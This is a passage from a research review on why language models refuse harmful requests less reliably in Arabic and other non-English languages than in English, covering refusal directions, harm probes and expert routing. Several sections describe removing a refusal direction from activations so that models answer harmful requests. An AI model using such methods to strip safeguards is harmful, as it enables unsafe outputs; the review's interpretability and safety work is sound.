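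Yoon and colleagues came closer to a direct test of carry-over by training two copies of the base version of Qwen3 8B. Both received the same 60,000 ordinary instruction examples, split equally among English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. One copy also received 20,000 more ordinary examples in those languages. The other instead received 20,000 English safety examples, chosen using the published recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of these safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and others are meant to prevent over-refusal.

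The researchers measured helpfulness, not refusal of harmful requests. They gave both copies harmless requests that look dangerous, 100 from each of three test sets in each language, and had GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful reply. Safety Cost is how often GPT-5-mini preferred the copy without safety training, so a figure above 50% means safety training made replies less helpful overall. Safety Cost was 57.9% in English, 41.4% in Arabic, 41.5% in Chinese, 43.8% in Vietnamese and 39.5% in Thai. The researchers dropped Korean because both copies often produced broken text in it.

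Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour learned from English examples largely failed to activate in the other languages. That would explain why Arabic replies lost no helpfulness, and it would support the claim that safety training carries over poorly. However, the experiment did not check whether either copy refused harmful Arabic requests. The safety-trained copy also gave better Arabic replies, which a failure to activate doesn't explain by itself. The safety examples may have taught the model to write fuller answers to harmless requests, a skill that may have carried over more easily than refusing did.

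The released models also gave mixed results. In Qwen3 32B, the effect on harmless requests was again smaller in Arabic than in English, by 13.3 points. But it was larger in Arabic by 12.9 points in Qwen2.5 and 19.3 points in Gemma 3. On ordinary instructions that don't look dangerous, this gap shrank to 8.2 points in Gemma and disappeared in Qwen2.5. These two models are cautious in Arabic too, and their caution affects harmless Arabic requests more than harmless English ones. Their problem seems to be less a lack of safety training than training that leaves them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Arabic.

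In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the harmful words in English prompts with placeholders, translated the resulting templates, and filled the gaps again in each language. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English requests in one test set, but it gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated versions, averaged over the languages tested. If this model's safety training followed Olmo 3's English-only recipe, that training mostly carried over to the other languages, but not completely. Olmo's pretraining text is also mostly English, so a shortage of text in other languages could explain part of the difference.

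Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on safety examples in 44 languages, and the models improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. This weakens the claim that every language needs its own refusal examples, although it doesn't show that English examples alone would be enough. The reported gains are averages, so the result for Arabic could be different.

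### Where the data explanations fail

The results for Japanese and Korean are hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the amount of text. All three models in Wang and colleagues' test complied more often in both languages than in Arabic, although Common Crawl contains considerably more Japanese than Arabic, and about as much Korean as Arabic.

The gap between Arabic and Korean varies by model, however. In Yoon and colleagues' test, Korean produced more unsafe replies than Arabic on both Qwen models but fewer on Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. The amount of Korean and Arabic on the web is the same for every developer, so it can't explain why the order changes between models. Differences in how developers select text and safety examples might explain it, and so might model size. Small models sometimes write broken Korean, as the two copies that Yoon and colleagues trained did, and this may raise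 their measured compliance.

Results in Thai hint that developers' choice of training data affects safety. Thai was the only one of the five non-English languages in Yoon and colleagues' study that Meta officially supports in Llama 3.3. The model gave unsafe replies to 8.9% of requests in Thai, compared with 7.9% in English and 12.7% to 16.2% in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Vietnamese. Chinese has far more web text than Thai, so these results fit deliberate training in Thai better than they fit the amount of text available. But Wang and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was less safe in Thai than in Arabic, so official support doesn't guarantee stronger refusals.

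A shortage of Arabic safety data also can't explain why some models fail most often in English. Zhang and colleagues found several such models. Neuwinger and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, which gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English requests in one test set and 5.3% of the translated ones. But in Yoon and colleagues' test, the same model gave about twice as many unsafe replies in Arabic as in English.

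The two studies used different requests and different judges, and Neuwinger and colleagues' translated requests contained new harmful terms in place of the original ones. Either difference might have made the English requests harder to refuse in one study than in the other. Llama's training data was the same in both studies, so a shortage of Arabic data cannot explain why its gap changed direction.

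## Do models use the same refusal mechanism in Arabic and English?

In the open models studied so far, Arabic and English refusals depend largely on the same mechanism. When Wang and colleagues removed the refusal direction they had found in English, most Arabic refusals disappeared too. If Arabic had its own mechanism, those refusals should have survived. But the evidence is less complete for Arabic than for German or Chinese, because Wang and colleagues only tested directions from other languages on Arabic and did not extract one from Arabic itself.

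### What a refusal direction is

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and record its activations. They pick one layer and one token position, usually among the fixed markers just before the reply. The direction is the average activation on the harmful requests minus the average on the harmless ones:

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless)

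Here x is the activation at the chosen layer and position, n is the number of harmful requests, and m is the number of harmless ones. Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual requests, such as topic or length, so the result mainly reflects what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model's average activation is (4, 6) on harmful English requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The direction is then (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A request's score along the direction measures how far its activation lies that way:

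score = (x₁r₁ + x₂r₂) / length of r

The average harmful request scores (4 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 7.2, and the average harmless one scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2. The table adds invented Arabic averages, scored along the same English direction.

| Requests | Average activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| English, harmful | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Arabic, harmless | (5, −1) | 2.2 |
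| Arabic, harmful | (6.5, 1) | 4.7 |

The harmless Arabic and English averages are far apart but have the same score, because the difference between them is perpendicular to the direction. A model can therefore represent a request's language without affecting its score. The harmful Arabic average has a lower score than the harmful English one. If the model refused everything above 4, the average harmful request would exceed that threshold by 3.2 in English but by only 0.7 in Arabic, so more individual Arabic requests would fall below it. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but a higher score generally makes a refusal more likely.

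Subtracting the Arabic averages gives the direction (6.5, 1) − (5, −1) = (1.5, 2), which is half as long as the English direction but points the same way. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 1, so the two languages share a direction, although the signal along it is weaker in Arabic.

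### The result in English

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that such a direction controls refusals in English. They computed one for each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In one test they removed the direction by cancelling the part of every activation that lies along it, so that harmful and harmless requests no longer differed in their scores. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the removal they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers.

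In a second test, they added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The two tests show that changing the score changes the reply.

Removing the direction did little other damage. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because some of its questions, such as those on conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse.

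The direction did not account for every refusal. With it removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests when it ran without its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and to 22.6% when it ran with that prompt. Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, had similar rates of harmful answers with and without their prompt. A further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference, which may also reflect how each family of models responds to system prompts in general.

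They also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. It might represent harm or danger, which then leads to refusal. This uncertainty is less of a problem for comparing Arabic and English, because a shared representation of danger that leads to refusal in both languages would still be a shared mechanism. A more serious limit is that these experiments need access to a model's activations. Outside researchers can't run them on commercial models such as Claude or GPT, so the findings below come from open models with 72 billion weights or fewer.

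### Removing and adding the direction in other languages

Wang and colleagues tested whether a direction found in English also works in other languages. They also tested the stronger idea that a direction found in any language the model handles well works in all the others.

Researchers tested whether a refusal direction computed from English requests also controls refusal in other languages. They computed one for each of several models of different sizes from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, removed it, and gave the models the 572 PolyRefuse requests in all 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every language on every model. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell from 99% to 2%, while the MMLU score barely changed, from 68.5 to 68.0.

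The check also included two other directions, computed in the same way but at other points in the model. Removing one left refusals at 100%. Removing the other cut them to 55% but also reduced the model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 52.4 to 32.8, so general damage may explain part of the drop in refusals. Only removing the chosen direction eliminated refusals without harming the model's other abilities.

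To test the stronger idea, Wang and colleagues took refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai and removed each in turn from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Compliance with harmful requests approached or exceeded 90% in all the other languages they call safety-aligned, meaning those where the models reliably refuse such requests. Of the 14 languages, they class only Yoruba as misaligned, so the result covers Arabic, where the three models' compliance had started at 3.8% to 16.3%. If Llama's Arabic rate rose from 6.1% to 90%, the model answered about 480 requests that it had previously refused. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also worked well in other languages.

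Some of these answers were harmless. In one Korean example, Gemma agreed to write something demeaning but produced a positive message instead. Wang and colleagues say that only a fairly small share of the newly compliant replies were like this, so they don't change the overall result.

Adding a direction from English, German or Thai had the opposite effect, reducing compliance with harmful requests to near zero in most languages. On Gemma, the English direction reduced it to 0% in most languages. Yoruba was the exception, with compliance on Gemma falling only from 58% to 28%.

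The direction must act before the model settles on the words of its reply, because a direction that only made English refusal phrases more likely could not produce these results. Models open their refusals with different tokens in different languages, such as "Ich" ("I") in German and a word of apology in Korean. If the German direction only made "Ich" more likely, removing it would hardly affect refusals in Korean or Arabic.

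Wang and colleagues also found high cosine similarity between refusal directions from different languages, strongest at about the same depth in the model. Their plots of harmful and harmless requests cover eight languages but not Arabic, so the evidence for Arabic comes from the steering tests.

### Limits of the evidence for Arabic

Before computing a direction in any language, Wang and colleagues dropped some of the harmful requests. They scored each request with the first-token measure described earlier:

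first-token measure = log(probability of refusal tokens) − log(probability of all other tokens)

The measure is zero when both probabilities are 50%, about 2.2 when refusal tokens have a 90% probability, and about −0.8 when they have a 30% probability. Wang and colleagues removed every harmful request with a negative value to make sure the activations were related to refusal.

Computing the directions only from requests that the model already tends to refuse is reasonable, but it limits what their similarity across languages can show. The similarity is evidence of how refusals work when they happen, whereas the Arabic gap consists of the requests that the model answers. On Llama, these are about 6% of the Arabic requests, and their activations may look quite different.

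The removal tests don't settle the question either, because they turn refusals into answers and so don't test requests that the model already answered. The addition tests are more useful. When researchers strengthened the signal, compliance fell almost to zero in most languages, so the models could refuse nearly all of those requests. This suggests that the later part of the mechanism works for these requests, but that the signal reaching it was too weak.

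In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests it answered and on those it refused. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of the answered requests, compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. They tested German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese. Some of the figures probably rest on very few requests, since Gemma answered only about eight of the 572 German ones in the main test. They did not test Arabic, but its compliance rates are similar to those of Thai and Chinese, so the subtraction would probably have a similar effect.

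Wang and colleagues also never computed a direction from Arabic requests. Their tests show that directions from other languages control Arabic refusals, but not whether an Arabic direction would control English ones. It might not, since their Yoruba direction carried over poorly to most other languages, though it did better on Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to examine this problem. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. The table gives the model's compliance rate for requests in each language after removing a refusal direction derived from English or one of the other three languages.

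| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English or Belarusian direction eliminated almost all refusals in English and Belarusian. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed English refusals and lowered compliance in Bashkir itself. Compliance with Bashkir and Tajik requests was already so high that it could not increase much, so Ivanova also calculated what share of the possible increase each removal achieved. By that measure, removing the English direction still had a large effect in both languages, while removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had little or none.

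Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals don't reliably control refusals in any language. The Tajik direction fits this only partly, since removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The results look more like a gradual decline than a sharp division. Adding the English direction also worked less well where refusals were weakest, cutting compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

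One likely reason is that the Bashkir direction is based on few refusals. If a model answers nearly all harmful requests in a language, the difference between harmful and harmless requests reflects their subject matter more than any tendency to refuse. Models may still use part of the shared mechanism in Bashkir, because the Bashkir direction resembles the English one in later layers than the one where Ivanova measured the English direction. Poor translation may also contribute. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

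Arabic refusals are much stronger than Bashkir or Tajik ones. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 16.3% of Arabic requests, a lower rate than Ivanova measured for Belarusian on the larger Qwen model. An Arabic refusal direction would therefore probably carry over at least as well as the Belarusian one. This prediction applies only to Modern Standard Arabic, because a dialect or spelling in which a model rarely refuses might behave more like Bashkir.

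### One direction or several?

Later researchers have questioned whether a single direction adequately describes refusal, even in English. Arditi and colleagues designed their method to produce one direction per model. They showed that this direction is enough to control most refusals, but they did not look for others.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They looked for cones, which are regions of activation space where every direction controls refusal. They described each cone by a few basic directions at right angles to one another. Any mixture of these also strengthens refusal, as long as none is subtracted. They found cones with up to five basic directions in every model they tested.

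In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a human being. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

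Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma 2 9B then refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should have refused and 93% to 100% of those it should have answered. The refusals differed mainly in style. Directions from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, while safety directions led to replies about illegality or harm.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and many others that appeared in only one or a few kinds. Each direction is a different mixture of these features, but all of them include some of the core.

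Their work weakens one part of the case for a shared mechanism across languages. If adding almost any refusal-related direction makes a model refuse nearly everything, it isn't surprising that a German direction makes it refuse in Arabic. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on harmful requests of adding directions, so their results don't show whether the models also began refusing harmless Arabic requests.

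Removing a direction is a stricter test. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from one kind of refusal, the model usually still refused most requests in a pool covering all 11 kinds. On Gemma, removing any one of these directions turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, compared with 81.1% for a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds. In contrast, when Wang and colleagues removed a direction computed from one language, most refusals in the other languages disappeared. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different requests, but it suggests that refusals vary more with the reason for refusing than with the language of the request.

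Ifebi and colleagues looked for several refusal directions and checked which ones carry over between languages. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. For each model, they fitted five directions and measured the margin, which is how much higher harmful requests scored than harmless ones.

The first direction's margin was larger in English than the average in other languages, at 9.7 versus 5.3 on Qwen, 6.1 versus 3.8 on Aya, and 2.8 versus 0.75 on Llama. For the other four directions, the margins outside English were near zero or negative. A negative margin means that harmless requests scored higher than harmful ones, so strengthening such a direction could make refusals less accurate in those languages.

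The fitting procedure rewarded directions that worked outside English, which makes the first direction's success less surprising and the failure of the other four more informative. One of the minor directions on Qwen distinguished Arabic from the other languages, so the model may treat Arabic requests somewhat differently. Ifebi and colleagues measured all this on stored activations without steering the models, so they didn't test whether that direction affects Arabic refusals.

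Several directions, then, seem to describe refusal in English better than one does. But only the main direction has been shown to matter across languages, and steering tests have linked it to refusals in Arabic.

### Why languages might share a mechanism

A shared mechanism makes sense if models convert other languages into something close to English before doing most of their processing. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) found that when Llama 2 models processed text in other languages, the words their middle layers came closest to producing were often English. Wang and colleagues cite this paper and several from 2025, and conclude that models trained mostly on English text often use English as an implicit intermediate step.

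On this account, a model's early layers turn an Arabic request into activations that resemble those for the same request in English. The middle layers work on these activations, and the last layers turn the result into Arabic words. English safety training would mostly change the middle layers, so Arabic requests would benefit from it without any Arabic examples. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. It would also explain why safety training has nearly as much effect in Arabic as in English on most of the models Yoon and colleagues tested.

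The same results would fit a model whose middle layers use a representation that belongs to no particular language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as those from English, as either account predicts. Which account is right could matter for Arabic, because if the middle layers are modelled on English, more may be lost in converting a language very unlike English, even if the model was trained on a lot of text in it.

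Models may also learn some refusal before safety training begins. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. If models do learn some refusal this early, safety training strengthens something they learned from text in many languages, which would help explain why the training's effects aren't confined to English.

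How much a model shares between languages seems to depend on what is being measured. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes in 17 languages to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, then tested each probe on the other languages. Accuracy fell as the languages became less alike (correlation −0.66). The Arabic probe was right only 49.7% of the time on Arabic itself, no better than guessing, and the paper ruled out a shortage of data as the reason. Probes for Hindi, Urdu and Turkish also failed.

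The steering results in the same study were different. Adding a language's grammar direction strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than adding a random direction of the same size did, and the strength of this effect did not correlate with the distance between languages. A direction can therefore influence a model in ways that probe accuracy doesn't predict, so Wang and colleagues' steering results are more informative about Arabic refusals than general findings about how much models share between languages.

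## Where does the refusal signal get lost?

If Arabic and English refusals depend on the same mechanism, then when a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Arabic, some of the signal that triggers refusal must be lost before it reaches that mechanism. Refusal counts don't show whether the model failed to represent the harm or represented it but didn't refuse, so researchers have to examine activations at particular layers and tokens to find where the signal is lost.

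### Recognizing harm and starting a refusal

Researchers often assume that the refusal direction also marks harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input, which is usually a fixed marker. They chose these points because models refused considerably fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusals form at the markers.

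One study compared a model's activations on its mistakes with those on harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by content. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it went on to refuse looked like other harmless ones. At the final marker, a few tokens later, the mistakes grouped by outcome, so a harmful request that the model answered looked like a harmless one that it answered. The model had represented the harm, but by the final marker its activations mostly reflected the coming reply.

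Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the last request token, gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

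The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is itself a refusal word. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the direction makes models decline requests or only makes words like "No" more likely. The researchers replied that the name mainly describes the direction's effect, and that it seems to produce refusal words fairly directly. This ambiguity doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, because making refusal words more likely can't turn "No" into "Certainly".

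Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. On Qwen2, a detector built on that signal correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated moderation model. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same distinction and describes a fine-tuning method that links the two directions more tightly.

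Scores measured at the end of a request need careful interpretation, however. In 71 of 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the final token largely explained the request's score along the harm direction. Arabic requests end in different tokens from English ones, so a difference in scores between the two languages may come partly from the final token.

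### How a weaker signal becomes a missed refusal

A shared mechanism can fail simply because its input is too weak. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model scores every request along its refusal direction and refuses when the score is above 2. In each language, the scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie within 1 of the average. The share of harmful requests that the model refuses is then:

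share refused = Φ(average score − 2)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With the same mechanism and threshold, the model refuses 97.7% of harmful requests if the average score is 4, 84.1% if it is 3, and 15.9% if it is 1. A fall in the average score from 4 to 3 lowers the refusal rate by 13.6 percentage points, while a fall from 3 to 2 lowers it by 34.1.

The same formula can turn measured compliance rates into rough distances from the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the English requests from Wang and colleagues and 6.1% of the Arabic ones. If its scores followed a bell curve, the average harmful request would lie about 2.1 standard deviations above the threshold in English and 1.5 in Arabic. The drop from English to Arabic is about half a standard deviation on Llama, 0.3 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.9 on Gemma 2 9B. In Yoruba, Llama's average would lie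 about one standard deviation below the threshold, a drop of about three from English. A modest weakening of the signal is enough to explain the Arabic gap, but the Yoruba gap would require a much larger one.

Scores for harmful requests alone don't show what kind of weakening has occurred. The scores of harmful and harmless requests may have moved closer together, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Or every score in the language may be lower by the same amount, so the two are still as easy to tell apart but more harmful requests fall below the threshold. The table adds harmless requests to the invented example.

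| Invented case | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Weaker separation | 3 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Uniform shift | 3 | −1 | 84.1% | 0.1% |

Weaker separation raises refusals of harmless requests from 2.3% to 15.9%, while a uniform shift nearly eliminates them. After a uniform shift, lowering the threshold to 1 would restore both English rates. With weaker separation, the lower threshold would also bring refusals of harmful requests back to 97.7%, but the model would then refuse half of all harmless ones.

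### Does weaker separation explain the gap?

Wang and colleagues attribute missed refusals outside English to weaker separation. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares each request's activation with the others:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the average distance to requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless, and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table lists two models' average scores, measured at the layer the refusal direction was taken from, and their compliance rates.

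| Language | Llama 3.1 8B silhouette | Llama 3.1 8B compliance | Gemma 2 9B silhouette | Gemma 2 9B compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% | 0.29 | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Separation is strongest in English on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 7B, but among the other languages the scores don't predict where refusals fail. On Llama, the order is nearly the reverse of what the explanation requires. Yoruba is better separated than German, yet Llama answered 82.9% of the Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones. Gemma fits better, since Yoruba has the lowest score, but it complied more than five times as often in Korean as in German despite almost identical scores for the two languages.

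The silhouette formula explains part of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues point out that Yoruba activations form compact groups, which can raise the score even when the groups are close together. Suppose requests lie on average 1 unit from others in their own group and 1.5 units from those in the other group. The silhouette is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 0.33. If the distances are 3 and 4, the difference between them doubles, but the silhouette falls to (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25. The score also counts distances in every direction of activation space, whereas refusal depends mainly on one. Shifting all activations equally away from refusal along that direction would lower the refusal rate without changing the silhouette.

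Plots of the same activations support the weak-signal account more directly. The harmful requests that the models answered always lay between the harmful and harmless groups, as borderline cases would. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as coming after the step where a model identifies harm, so low separation could mean that the model missed the harm or that the harm signal faded later. They reported no silhouette score for Arabic.

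### Is the harm still readable outside English?

Ifebi and colleagues tested whether harmfulness itself can be detected in a model's layers, in 18 languages including Arabic. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, so that a probe could not separate them by length or phrasing. For every language and layer, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart and scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

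In the top three of the four language tiers, probe AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Arabic is in the second tier, so the probes could detect harm in Arabic requests on all three models. Arabic is also among the languages whose harmful and harmless activations stayed well separated at every depth. The probes began to fail only in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they did little better than guessing in the late layers.

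A model can fail to refuse even in languages where a probe works. Qwen answered 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili, a third-tier language. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal in such languages exists but does not reach far enough along the refusal direction to cross a threshold. The models' behaviour fits this account. For nearly every combination of language and request format, a model either mostly refused or mostly answered. Llama and Aya mostly refused in 75% of the second-tier combinations but only 31% of the third-tier ones, and Qwen's share fell from 88% to 50%.

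Each language had its own probe, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model represents harm in that language the same way as in English. Ifebi and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the activation patterns used by the English probes and those used by the other probes. It was 40 to 65 degrees even for high-resource languages, depending on the model, and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest tier. A signal 60 degrees from the English one keeps half its strength along the English direction (cos 60° = 0.5), and at 85 degrees it keeps 9%. The angles grew with each lower resource tier, so Arabic should lose somewhat more than Spanish or German and much less than Yoruba.

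The minor refusal direction that sets Arabic apart on Qwen probably reflects something particular to Arabic rather than a general weakness outside English. The strengths of the minor directions across languages hardly correlate with one another (correlations below 0.2).

Two studies in 2026 compared harm signals between languages more directly and reached opposite results. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major languages of India. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the direction in each Indian language, and the Indian languages' directions had a similarity of about 0.95 with one another.

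Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no match. They translated harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct them, and compared the resulting directions with the English one in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their main measure is the share of the English signal that survives in the other language:

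share retained = cosine similarity × (length of the other language's direction / length of the English direction)

Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10%, while Swahili on Llama retained 27%. Six of the 12 values were negative, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower along the English direction than harmless ones.

The same formula gives a very different figure for Sarvam-30B, where the Indian languages retain 53% to 60% of the English signal. The harm direction has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Requests in the Indian languages therefore point in nearly the same direction as English ones, but less strongly. In the invented example, a loss of that size would turn some refusals into answers without changing how the mechanism works.

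### From recognition to reply

Sarvam-30B still complied with some harmful requests in the Indian languages even though it represented those requests as harmful, so something also goes wrong after the harm is recognized. Kompella and Mahajan found that the requests the model refused scored higher along the harm direction than those it answered, but the gap peaked at 0.95 standard deviations, in layer 9. They also found that the difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it answered was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 or less. The length of this difference grew from 2.2 early in the model, in layer 4, to 81.7 at the end, in layer 18.

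The harm signal still influences the reply. The effect of adding the harm direction once, in a single pass through the model, faded within about two layers. Adding it at every token of the reply turned 65% of the answers to harmful requests into refusals, while the model refused only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size turned about 13% of the harmful-request answers into refusals. In a separate comparison, adding the harm direction in layer 8 restored 93% of refusals, but adding it in layer 14 restored only 29%. Whether the model refuses seems to be settled around layers 11 and 12.

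After that point, processing differs by language. In Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain 128 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only six of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely linked to harm, then compared the lists for English and each Indian language. They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts on the two lists. If the lists share six experts, they contain 14 distinct experts, and the overlap is 6 / 14 = 0.43.

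The average overlap was 0.43 in layer 11 and 0.03, no higher than chance, in layer 18. It rose and fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

This is a plausible way for a shared signal to produce uneven refusals. Training mostly on English refusals might teach the late English experts to refuse while giving the late experts for other languages little refusal training. But the overlap is only a correlation, and the study did not test whether changing those experts closes the gap. The three small models with the clearest Arabic results (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) have no separate experts, so any similar split in them would have to take another form.

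Ifebi and colleagues also found that recognizing harm and refusing were only loosely connected. On Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal at the end of the request tended to have a weaker refusal signal just before the reply, with correlations of −0.79 and −0.68. On Qwen the correlation was positive, at 0.53. If the harm signal contributed to refusal in the same way on every model, all three correlations should have been positive. Each correlation is based on only 18 languages, and a few low-resource ones could account for much of it.

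### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers using the same names for different things. The table shows how each of the four studies computed its main direction and where in the model it took the readings.

| Study | What the direction compares | Where in the input | Layer | Languages besides English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests, keeping only harmful ones that the model tends to refuse | Markers after the request | The layer where removing the direction worked best | 13, including Arabic |
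| Ifebi and colleagues | Refused and answered requests | Last token before the reply | All layers | 17, including Arabic |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Harmful and harmless requests | Within the input | Mainly layer 11 of 19 | 5 Indian languages |
| Oppong and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Last token of the input | Mainly layer 16 | 4 African languages |

Oppong and colleagues call their direction a refusal direction, and Kompella and Mahajan call theirs a harm direction, but both subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Different definitions therefore don't explain the gap between 10% and 50% or more.

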